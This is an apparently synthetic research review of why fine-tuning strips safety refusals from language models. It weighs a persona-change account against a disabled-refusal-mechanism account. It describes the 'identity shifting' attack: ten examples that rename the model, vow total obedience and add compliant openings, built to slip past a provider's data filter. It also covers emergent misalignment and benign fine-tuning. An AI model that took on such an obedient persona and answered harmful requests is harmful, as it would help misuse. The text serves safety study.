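# Identity-Shifting and Benign Fine-Tuning as Tests of Where a Language Model's Safety Behavior Resides

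## Safety training and two explanations of how it is lost

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers add it once the model can already write and answer questions, and a little further training can undo it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. After training on ten examples that renamed the model as a wholly obedient agent but contained nothing openly harmful, both models answered most harmful requests. Training on harmless task data had a similar but weaker effect.

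Those results don't show what the models lost. The training may have replaced the assistant's character with one that has different values, or it may have left the character intact and disabled only the mechanism that produces refusals. Seeing a model answer a harmful request isn't enough to tell which happened, but the two cases differ in what else has changed about the model and in what a developer would have to protect or restore.

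### From base model to assistant

During pre-training, a language model learns to continue documents of every kind, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The result, called a base model, does not write as any one speaker. It continues a physics lecture as a lecturer would and a forum argument as someone in the argument would. Researchers can already get a rough assistant from a base model by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an early version that simply placed fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question.

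Developers make this behavior reliable through post-training, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) on dialogues of the same form. They may train the model to imitate human-written answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, or train it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with refusal as the desired answer.

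Refusals tend to be formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1 percent of a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that a chat version of Google's Gemma began 96.7 percent of its responses with "I am unable". The Llama and Gemma chat models gave harmful answers to 0 and 2.1 percent of the requests, while their base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent.

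Safety training does not erase the knowledge a model needs to give harmful answers. Ten examples that contain no harmful words cannot teach a model to write malware, so a model that writes malware after being fine-tuned on them already had the ability. The fine-tuning must have removed whatever kept the model from using that ability.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In the standard setup, which Qi and colleagues used in 2023, each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (text placed before the conversation that tells the model who it is or how to behave), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the existing weights $\theta$ that solves

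$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the target answer to each prompt as likely as possible. The formula has no term for refusals. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, training neither rewards nor penalizes how the model responds to them, so refusals last only if the weight changes that fit the examples happen to leave them intact. The formula also covers only the prompts in the dataset, so the model's behavior under other prompts is a by-product.

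### Counting refusals

To measure how much safety behavior remains, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually another language model, grade the answers. Several fine-tuning experiments use the same set, which Qi and colleagues built for their 2023 paper and later papers call HEx-PHI. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation and tailored financial advice. The team left out a few forbidden uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the models mostly complied with those requests anyway.

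The categories in HEx-PHI come from company policy, so a "harmful" answer is one that a company prohibited in 2023, whether or not it would hurt anyone. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) keeps only five of the eleven categories to cover "genuinely harmful" content. It drops financial advice and campaigning, among others.

In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 judged each answer. It received the policy, the request, the answer and a rubric, and returned a score from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the user asked). The paper's harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers score 5. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues count every answer the judge finds harmful. They call the share of such answers the attack success rate when someone has attacked the model first.

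Four members of the 2023 team also graded 400 answers by hand. Their agreement with GPT-4 on the exact score was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.54. On whether an answer was harmful, kappa was 0.79. The 2023 rate depends on an exact score of 5, so it uses the measure on which GPT-4 and the human graders agreed less.

The measured rate of harmful answers can vary widely with the judge used. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples and scored its answers with five judges. GPT-4 gave 91.8 percent of the answers the highest harmfulness score. A keyword check, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase, flagged 90.9 percent. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3 percent, and two toxicity classifiers flagged under 3 percent each, because these tools detect abusive or explicit language,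 which a working fraud scheme may not contain.

The two judges that agreed so well there disagreed on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The keyword check put the rate of harmful responses at 44.6 percent, and GPT-4 put it at 31.8 percent. That gap matters for benign fine-tuning because the effect is small. The keyword check erred in both directions. It counted a smuggling guide as a refusal because the guide contained the word "illegal", and it counted as harmful a post about responsible gambling that the model wrote instead of the betting scam the user wanted.

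*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. When attacks put the request into a language with little training data, keyword matching counted 96.0 percent of them as successful, while a model-based judge counted 2.7 percent. The most likely reason is that a list of English refusal phrases does not detect a refusal in another language or a garbled answer.

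Even one judge applied to two models can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

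In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers are nevertheless 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about attacks through prompts and excluded fine-tuning, but the same calculation applies to any judge. Fine-tuning changes the style of a model's answers as well as their content, so a judge may misjudge the fine-tuned model's answers more or less often than the original's.

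*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack, and found that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and the attacks used prompts rather than fine-tuning. The HEx-PHI results are still informative, but this finding is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points.

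Papers also differ in how they use HEx-PHI. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) sets aside 55 of the requests for its defense and tests on the other 275, while *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) replaces GPT-4 as the judge with WildGuard, a classifier that answers yes or no. The number of attempts matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. The most reliable comparison is therefore between the same model before and after fine-tuning, with the same requests, judge and number of tries. Differences between papers' results are informative only when they are large.

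### The character explanation

The character explanation holds that refusals vanish because fine-tuning replaced or altered the assistant persona, the character a model enacts when it answers users. The fullest version of this explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. On their account, a base model has learned to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. The model refuses because the Assistant is the kind of character that won't help with harm.

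Under this model, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The best-known support is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is probably malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code no longer implies malice, and the broad misbehavior does not appear.

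Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identifies a direction in GPT-4o's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes this direction more active, and researchers could increase or reduce the misbehavior by strengthening or weakening it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories take on the habits of whichever characters most resemble an AI assistant.

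The rule explains the ten renaming examples well. An agent that announces its total obedience is good evidence of a character that obeys, and such a character does not refuse. The rule fits benign fine-tuning less well. The old Assistant would have written a sound summary or a correct piece of arithmetic anyway, so these examples should provide little evidence about which character is answering. One can reply that a long run of immediate answers with no refusals suggests a tool that does as it is told. That may be right, but it looks like an explanation made after the fact.

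Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they lay out a range of views. At one end, the underlying network has its own aims and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator and every aim belongs to a character.

One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of their account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one, and had it continue the message. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Its base model showed no such bias. The text was part of the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the network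 writes.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) applied the test to OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints. The tilt appeared at one post-training stage of the model's Instruct version but at no stage of its parallel Think version, so post-training does not automatically produce it. Narrow fine-tuning of the kind that causes emergent misalignment weakened or reversed the tilt, although it trained the model only on the assistant's turns. We would expect this result if a change in the assistant's character leaked into the user's turns.

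### The mechanism explanation

According to the mechanism explanation, safety training installed a narrow process that produces refusals, and fine-tuning disabled it but left the rest of the assistant in place. The model would keep its knowledge, manner and stated values. It might still detect that a request is harmful, but nothing would turn that detection into a refusal.

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In their account, training makes an opening like "I cannot" likely, and a refusal follows because that is how such a sentence ordinarily continues. Other work attributes refusal to a "refusal direction", a single direction in the model's activations whose removal stops the model from refusing. The two proposals are compatible, since this direction could determine the opening words.

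None of this directly contradicts the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a network simulates characters as before, then passes the result through a "content filter" that post-training added. They also cite studies that found a small share of internal features (under 1 percent in one study) only after post-training. Some of these features relate to refusal, so they could be part of a separate safety mechanism. But as Marks and colleagues note, new features might equally be extensions of the Assistant.

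The character explanation predicts different behavior from the broken-refusal explanation only if traits tend to change together, as they do in people. If fine-tuning changed only the character's unwillingness to help with harm, the model would behave like an intact character with a broken refusal process, and no behavioral experiment could distinguish the two. But if traits change together, a character that will help with anything probably also differs from the original Assistant in other traits, such as honesty or concern for third parties.

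### Drift and dependence on the prompt

Fine-tuning might also have a less specific effect than either of these, eroding safety behavior along with much else because it changes many weights at once. Qi and colleagues raised this possibility for benign data in 2023, calling it catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while they learn new ones. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, treat such side effects as a general hazard of fine-tuning, since training on a few examples often changes unrelated behavior.

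The 2023 measurements of general ability only partly fit the drift explanation. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of ordinary assistant tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning, 7.46 after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, and 6.68 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The model trained on harmful examples lost nearly all its refusals but kept more of its ability than the Alpaca model, which lost far fewer refusals. If refusals had declined along with general ability, the Alpaca model should have lost more of them. The comparison is crude, because Alpaca's answers are worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's default answers, and a model that imitates them will score lower for that reason alone.

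The remaining possibility is that both safety behavior and its loss depend on the prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes how this can make a test result ambiguous. If every training example has the same system prompt, a test with a different prompt may show little change, either because the training failed or because the model learned the new behavior only for the training prompt.

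In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues tested each model under the system prompt from its own training data. This makes the before-and-after comparison fair, but it cannot show whether the refusals would have come back under a different prompt. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent across the system prompts in the study.

### What each explanation predicts

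Six observations could help distinguish the explanations. "Regret" here means only that the model, when asked afterwards, states that it should not have given the harmful answer. Most of the entries are inferences from the general form of each explanation, and defenders of either one could amend them.

| Observation after fine-tuning | Character changed | Refusal mechanism disabled | General drift | Dependence on the prompt |
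|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Fits the new character, in name or in values | Still that of the old assistant, including the claim that it declines harmful requests | Vague or inconsistent | Changes only under prompts like those in training |
| Traits other than refusal | Shift together, in a direction that fits the new character | Stay as they were | Many habits and abilities get somewhat worse | Shift, if at all, only under the training prompt |
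| Recognition of harm | Can survive: the new character may know and not mind | Survives, if the process acted after recognition | Weakens | Survives |
| Obedience to a prompt that asks for refusals | High for an obedient character, low for a malicious one | Low, unless the model can produce refusals by another route | Partial | High, if the new prompt differs enough from the training prompt |
| Regret after complying | Absent | Present | No stable pattern | Present, if the follow-up question falls outside the trained pattern |
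| Ease of repair | Quick, if the old persona is still there to select | Quick, if the process is only suppressed | Slow, with many examples of many kinds | Immediate, with a change of prompt |

Quick repair is evidence against drift, but it does not help decide between the character and mechanism explanations, because a changed persona may also be quick to repair. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and brought its misalignment score back to zero with 120 examples of secure code. OpenAI's researchers think that misalignment was a change of persona. If they are right, quick repair does not show that the old assistant was intact underneath.

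Recognition of harm has the same weakness as evidence. A model that still marks a request as harmful while answering it could have a broken refusal process, or it could be enacting a character that doesn't care about the harm. Only a loss of recognition would help decide between the two explanations, and it would favor drift. Similarly, a model that refuses when its prompt tells it to may be enacting an obedient character that is following another instruction, or its old behavior may return whenever the prompt changes.

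How a model describes itself after benign fine-tuning can help distinguish between the four explanations, because the training data doesn't mention the model's identity. Self-description doesn't help when the training examples give the model a new name, because the model could learn to repeat that name under any of the four.

The character and mechanism explanations therefore differ most directly in what they predict about regret and about traits other than refusal. Testing for regret needs a further control. If the model's change is tied to requests like those in the fine-tuning data, it might express regret only because the question "should you have answered that?" looks different from them. A cleaner test asks the question in the same format, and under the same system prompt, as the fine-tuning examples.

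## Ten examples that rename the assistant

Qi and colleagues wrote their ten renaming examples to get past a filter. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data and screened the uploads for harmful content. The team wanted to know whether a dataset with nothing to flag could still remove a model's refusals, and found that it could on both models they tried. The experiment also gives some evidence about what the models lost, but the team didn't design it for that, and the examples change too many things at once to give a clear answer.

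### The examples and the results

The ten examples are short conversations that the team wrote by hand. All share a system prompt that renames the model and orders it to obey the user. In five, the user asks the agent about itself, and it answers that obedience comes first and that it won't judge instructions by its own principles. In the other five, the user sets an everyday task, such as explaining a scientific idea or giving a simple recipe. The agent opens with a fixed statement that agrees to help and gives its new name, then does the task. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the team's GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten.

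Qi and colleagues varied the number of training passes through the ten examples and tested each model on the 330 HEx-PHI requests. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5.

| Model | Before training | 3 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

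After ten passes, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully carried out 288 of the 330 harmful requests. It had carried out none before.

Llama-2-7b-Chat changed sooner. Its training used all ten examples together for each change to the weights, so one pass was one update, and after three updates the model fully carried out 179 requests. Three updates on harmless text are unlikely to have built a new character from nothing, or to have worn away a large body of learned behavior. More likely they redirected the model toward something it could already do. That fits both the character explanation and the mechanism explanation, but it fits general drift poorly. (Llama's fall between five and ten passes amounts to 13 requests, too few to interpret.)

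The mean scores support the same conclusion, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After five passes its mean was 3.08, and 162 answers scored 5. The other 168 must have averaged about 1.2, which is close to outright refusal. So the partly trained model mostly either refused or did everything the user asked. If fine-tuning had gradually eroded its safety behavior, we would expect more hedged or partial answers. The pattern is less clear for Llama, whose answers below 5 averaged about 2.5 after three passes.

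GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost general ability, with its MT-Bench score falling from 8.00 to 6.62 after ten passes. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the score by about as much, but the Alpaca model still refused far more often, so the loss of ability can't explain the loss of refusals.

On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, Qi and colleagues counted answers without a stock refusal phrase. After ten passes, these made up 86.9 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 93.9 percent from Llama, whose rate on HEx-PHI was only 68.2 percent. The two tests use different requests and different standards. An answer that neither refuses nor delivers anything useful counts toward the AdvBench rate but not the HEx-PHI rate, which requires a score of 5 from GPT-4.

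Other groups have reproduced the basic result. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same ten examples, and about 75 percent of its answers received the top harm score. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the same model's mean harm score rose from 1.02 to 4.2. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) repeats the experiment with ten updates in total and uses the resulting model to test attempts at repair.

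Researchers now also use the test routinely to evaluate defenses. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues extended the ten examples to 100 in the same format because ten were too few for their training setup. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) still uses identity shifting to test a defense, and reports that the defense holds the attack success rate to 0.0 percent. Most of these repeats used only the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model of 2023. They make the effect on that model hard to doubt, but they provide less evidence about other models.

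### Comparison with openly harmful examples

In the same 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on ten openly harmful examples, each a harmful request with an answer that fulfills it. After five passes, the harmfulness rate was 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0 percent for Llama, compared with 49.1 and 72.1 percent for the renaming examples. The harmful examples were more effective only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the renaming examples nearly caught up there after five more passes.

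The comparison isn't exact, because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Still, a model can evidently start giving harmful answers without being trained on any. It can learn from the renaming examples whatever it learns from the harmful ones that affects refusals.

Under the character explanation, that shared lesson is about who is answering, since one dataset shows a character helping with harm and the other shows a character promising to help with anything. Under the mechanism explanation, both datasets train the model to comply immediately, which is enough to disable whatever produces a refusal. We can't tell from the rates which explanation is right. Similar rates also don't imply a common cause. Leong and colleagues found top scores about 75 percent of the time for both kinds of data on Llama, but the two kinds of training had changed the inside of the network in different ways.

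### The new prompt without the training

The "before training" column in the table is also a control. Qi and colleagues tested the original models with the new system prompt and put the harmful requests in the same format as the training tasks. The 0 percent is therefore the result of a prompt that renames the model and orders it to obey, without any training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean score was 1.00, so it declined practically every request.

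The order to obey seems to have made GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly less compliant. Under the standard Alpaca prompt and before any fine-tuning, the same model fully carried out 18 of the requests, or 5.5 percent. Qi and colleagues note that the renaming prompt often triggered refusals, and suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to resist such role-play, which was already a popular way to attack chatbots.

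This control rules out the simplest objection, that the prompt made the model comply and the training was incidental. The character explanation can still account for why the model kept refusing when the prompt alone told it that it was someone else. Safety training had probably taught the Assistant that such prompts come from people trying to trick it, so the prompt was evidence about the user and left the character unchanged. On this account, the ten training examples are evidence about the character, because in them the model itself speaks as the new agent.

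The control shows that the prompt isn't enough on its own, but not whether the training is, because the team tested the fine-tuned models only under their training prompt. Leong and colleagues partly answered this for Llama by removing the system prompt, and they found no notable change in the harm score. It's unclear from their wording whether they also removed it during training, but either way Llama complied without a system prompt telling it to.

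### Four changes in one dataset

The harder problem is that the ten examples differ from ordinary conversations in four ways at once. They give the model a new name, state a duty to obey, teach it an opening that signals compliance, and put the user's tasks in a distinctive format that the harmful test requests also use. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) similarly notes that the identity text appears in both the requests and the answers, and that the fine-tuned model then answers every request affirmatively, including illegal ones.

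Any of the last three could plausibly produce much of the result without the others. The format could do so if the model learns to answer requests phrased in a certain way with a certain opening sentence, followed by the thing requested. When a harmful request arrives in the same phrasing, the model produces the same opening, and a harmful answer is the natural continuation. This doesn't require the model to have taken on a new identity. The duty to obey doesn't require that either, since the model might have learned to put instructions above everything else while otherwise remaining the same assistant under whatever name.

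| What changed | Where it appeared in training | Where it appeared in the test | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | System prompt, requests and answers | System prompt and requests | A new name for an agent that keeps the old assistant's values |
| The stated duty to obey | System prompt and self-descriptions | System prompt | The same promises of obedience under the model's original name |
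| The affirmative opening | Answers to everyday tasks | Nowhere, unless the model wrote it | The same examples with the opening taken out |
| The request format | Everyday tasks | Every harmful request | The same harmful requests in plain wording |

Qi and colleagues ran none of these controls. Testing every combination of the four ingredients, each present or absent, would take $2^4 = 16$ versions of the dataset. The paper reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples costs under 20 cents, so money is unlikely to have been the obstacle. The team wanted to show that moderating training data could fail. Combining several promising ingredients in one dataset was sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor way to find out which ingredient worked.

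Later work offers more direct evidence about the opening than about any other ingredient. Leong and colleagues measured the scores (logits) that Llama assigns to possible first words of an answer to a harmful request. After training on the renaming examples, the score for "Of", the first word of the fixed opening, had risen by 8.6 on average. That makes "Of" more than 5,000 times as likely as before, relative to a word whose score stayed the same. The score for "Sorry" had fallen by 5.1. So the model had learned the opening and applied it to harmful requests.

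The opening words are only part of the cause. When Leong and colleagues forced the model to begin its answers with as many as 50 tokens of a refusal, it still gave about half as many unsafe answers as it did with no forced opening. If the first words were the only difference between refusing and complying, supplying them should have restored the refusal nearly every time. Other experiments hold the first words in place during training, and still others change the name or the prompt without teaching obedience.

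Asking each fine-tuned model who it is would have taken almost no extra work, but the paper gives only the harmfulness results. The new name alone would prove little, but the answer would be informative if a model had taken on the name without becoming compliant, or the reverse. After three passes, GPT-3.5 Turbo still did not fully comply with 306 of the 330 requests. If it was already calling itself by the new name at that point, then taking on the name and losing the refusals are separate events. If it wasn't, the two may have happened together.

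Qi and colleagues also trained Llama with methods that adjust far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does, and the same check is missing there, where it might have mattered most. One of these methods, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to the network. The renaming examples worked almost as well with it as with full fine-tuning (67.3 percent against 72.1). The rate was 13.9 percent with LLaMA-Adapter, another lightweight method, and 0 percent with prefix tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a short run of extra inputs.

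Prefix tuning on other data did weaken the model's refusals. A hundred openly harmful examples produced a harmfulness rate of 42.4 percent, and Alpaca produced 24.8 percent. With prefix tuning, then, general instructions removed more refusals than explicit vows of obedience did. This would count against the character explanation if the model had learned its new identity and refused anyway. But ten examples may well have been too few for prefix tuning to teach the model anything, since Alpaca has about 50,000, and in that case the result would not be a problem for the explanation.

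### "Identity shifting" as a hypothesis

The paper calls its method an identity shifting attack. The name accurately describes the data, because the examples show a model with a different identity. It can also be read as the character explanation of what happened inside the model, in which training shifted the model's identity and the refusals disappeared because they belonged to the old one. That explanation is more an assumption of the experiment than something it tests.

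Qi and colleagues describe the cause inconsistently. In one place they write that the examples lead the model to put obedience first, but in the caption to their overview figure they describe the data as tricking models into always producing affirmative openings, which is much closer to the mechanism explanation. They designed the ten examples by combining two older kinds of prompt attack, one that gives the model a role to play and one that gets it to begin with agreement.

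A new identity alone also doesn't make a dataset identity-shifting. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* separates identity shifting from the ordinary role-play in many fine-tuning datasets, where the model speaks as, say, a medical professional because the task is medical. Such a role carries no promise to obey. If replacing the Assistant were enough to weaken refusals, any sufficiently different role should weaken them, but if the effect came from the content of the new character, only roles that imply compliance should. The ten examples can't separate these possibilities because they contain only one role, which is defined by obedience.

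The label affects what a developer would do. A developer who believes the new identity made the model comply will try to make the assistant's character harder to replace, or screen training data for claims about who the model is. One who attributes the compliance to the opening words of the answers will protect those words and may not care what the model calls itself. Qi and colleagues found that adding ten safety examples to the renaming data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 87.3 to 13.0 percent. That result is useful to a developer on either view, so it doesn't settle which is right.

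### Re-ordering the same examples

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) provides the main evidence against the identity explanation. Re-ordering the same ten examples before fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat lowered the attack success rate from 78 percent to as low as 8 percent.

Shuffling the examples leaves the name, the promises and the openings unchanged. If the model stops refusing because of what it learns about its identity from the examples, their order shouldn't matter much. Order mattered a great deal, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the identity explanation may be incomplete or even wrong, and that the composition of the dataset may be the main reason the model stops refusing.

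Errors by the judge can't explain a gap of that size. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, and a comparison with human labelers on 100 answers gave a false positive rate of 12 percent and a false negative rate of 14 percent. Solving the formula for the expected measured rate for the true share $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.12}{0.86 - 0.12} \approx 0.89$$

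for the original order. For the worst shuffle, the measured 8 percent is below the false positive rate, so the true share could be zero. If the judge made errors at those rates here too, correcting for them makes the gap wider.

It is less clear that the finding applies to the original experiment. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama, every update used all ten examples together. Each update depended on the sum of the ten gradients (the directions in which the individual examples push the weights), so shuffling the examples could have changed nothing beyond rounding. Xie and colleagues write that they used the original settings, but their appendix says they trained all models on one example at a time. If that includes this comparison, as the result itself suggests, they showed that a different version of the training is sensitive to order, not that Qi and colleagues' 72.1 percent depended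 on it. Whether order mattered for GPT-3.5 Turbo is unknown, because OpenAI's service controlled everything about the training except the number of passes.

When training does take examples one at a time, order can matter for reasons that have nothing to do with their meaning. Suppose there are two examples with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and that plain gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta$ on each. Taking them in one order rather than the other changes the final weights by approximately

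$$\eta^2 \left( H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2 \right)$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. Because step sizes are far below 1, $\eta^2$ is tiny. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that this reassuring result fails for AdamW, a standard training algorithm and the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so an example's position affects how much of its push has been applied by the end. The effect of order is then proportional to $\eta$ itself, and Sweeney finds that it can be large enough to reverse a close comparison between two fine-tuned models.

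Seventy points is a large difference, and Sweeney's analysis covers only small, local changes in the weights. The original results suggest how a small change might have a large effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 7.3 to 87.3 percent between three and ten passes over identical data, and partway through, it mostly either refused or complied in full. During such a steep transition, a new order that only slowed learning could move the model a long way in either direction. If so, the shuffled model had not yet learned whatever the examples teach, and more training might have been enough.

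The phrase *worst case* implies that Xie and colleagues tried several orders and that others lowered the rate less, but one extreme result doesn't show how much the rate varies between orders. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers harmless task data, repeats its fine-tuning runs five times with different random seeds. Repeating the runs in the same way for the original order and several shuffles would show whether the original order is special or whether training on these ten examples is erratic.

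Elsewhere in their paper, Xie and colleagues report results for ten models with shuffled versions of the data. Llama-2-7b-Chat's success rate there is 50 percent on the full AdvBench set, far above 8 percent, but this figure may be wrong. Success appears to mean a score of 4 or 5. If so, a model that succeeds half the time must have a mean score of at least 2.5, but the table gives 2.02, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

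The same table gives success rates of about 11 percent for GPT-4o, 16 percent for GPT-4.1 and 49 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first two are much newer than the models in the original experiment. Xie and colleagues suggest that weaker models are easier to persuade into absolute obedience. That may be true, but it seems partly at odds with their earlier doubts, because the identity explanation describes something close to a model that training can persuade to obey.

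GPT-4o's mean score was 3.15. If only 11 percent of its answers scored above 3, nearly all the rest must have scored exactly 3, which the judge's instructions assign to answers that agree to help but provide nothing useful. If both numbers are right, GPT-4o learned to sound obedient on almost every request but gave real help on few of them. This would mean that, at least in that model, the new agent's tone can be separated from the willingness to do harm. A character theorist could answer that the model was playing the new part badly, or that ten examples gave it the new agent's manner and left the old assistant's values in place.

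So the re-ordering result weakens the claim that the meaning of the ten examples is enough to explain their effect. It weakens the general character explanation much less. That explanation doesn't require a network to learn a character equally well from every ordering of the data, just as a network need not learn arithmetic equally well from every ordering. The result also adds little support to the mechanism explanation, because the affirmative openings were in the data whatever the order.

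A shuffled model that had taken on the new identity and still refused would count against the character explanation. In this comparison, Xie and colleagues measured only how harmful the answers were. If the model with the 8 percent success rate introduced itself by its new name and promised to obey, but refused nearly every harmful request, it had learned the description of the character without the behavior. If it introduced itself as the old assistant, the shuffle had kept it from learning the new identity, and the character explanation would predict its refusals.

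## Fine-tuning on harmless task data

The ten renaming examples contain promises of obedience, so it isn't very surprising that a model trained on them obeys. Ordinary task data has no such promises, but Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on it removed some refusals from both models they tested. Later teams got large effects from a hundred harmless examples.

### Whole datasets

The 2023 experiments used three common datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions. LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images, so the team connected Llama-2-7b-Chat to an image encoder. The team trained each model for one pass through the data. The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI.

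| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not run | not run | 0% | 18.8% |

The first benign fine-tuning result came from training on whole datasets, which for Alpaca means about 50,000 examples, while the renaming result came from training on only a few.

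Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to have moved the models from refusal to full compliance on some requests and left them about as unhelpful as before on the rest. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean score was 2.47 out of 5. Since 31.8 percent of its answers scored 5, the others must have averaged about 1.3, close to outright refusal. The corresponding average for Llama is about 1.2.

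In all five combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the pre-training text was skewed. Either would make some refusals weaker to begin with, and weaker refusals would probably fail first however fine-tuning erodes safety. The pattern is a problem only for a very simple character explanation, in which the model becomes someone who will help with anything, because such a character would have no reason to help with fraud more readily than with hate speech.

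### A hundred examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, got a much larger effect from 100 examples. They searched Alpaca and Dolly for harmless examples whose activations or gradients in Llama-2-7b-Chat resembled those of openly harmful examples, then trained the model on the closest matches. GPT-3.5 scored the trained model's answers to AdvBench prompts, and the table gives the share that scored 5, averaged over five runs.

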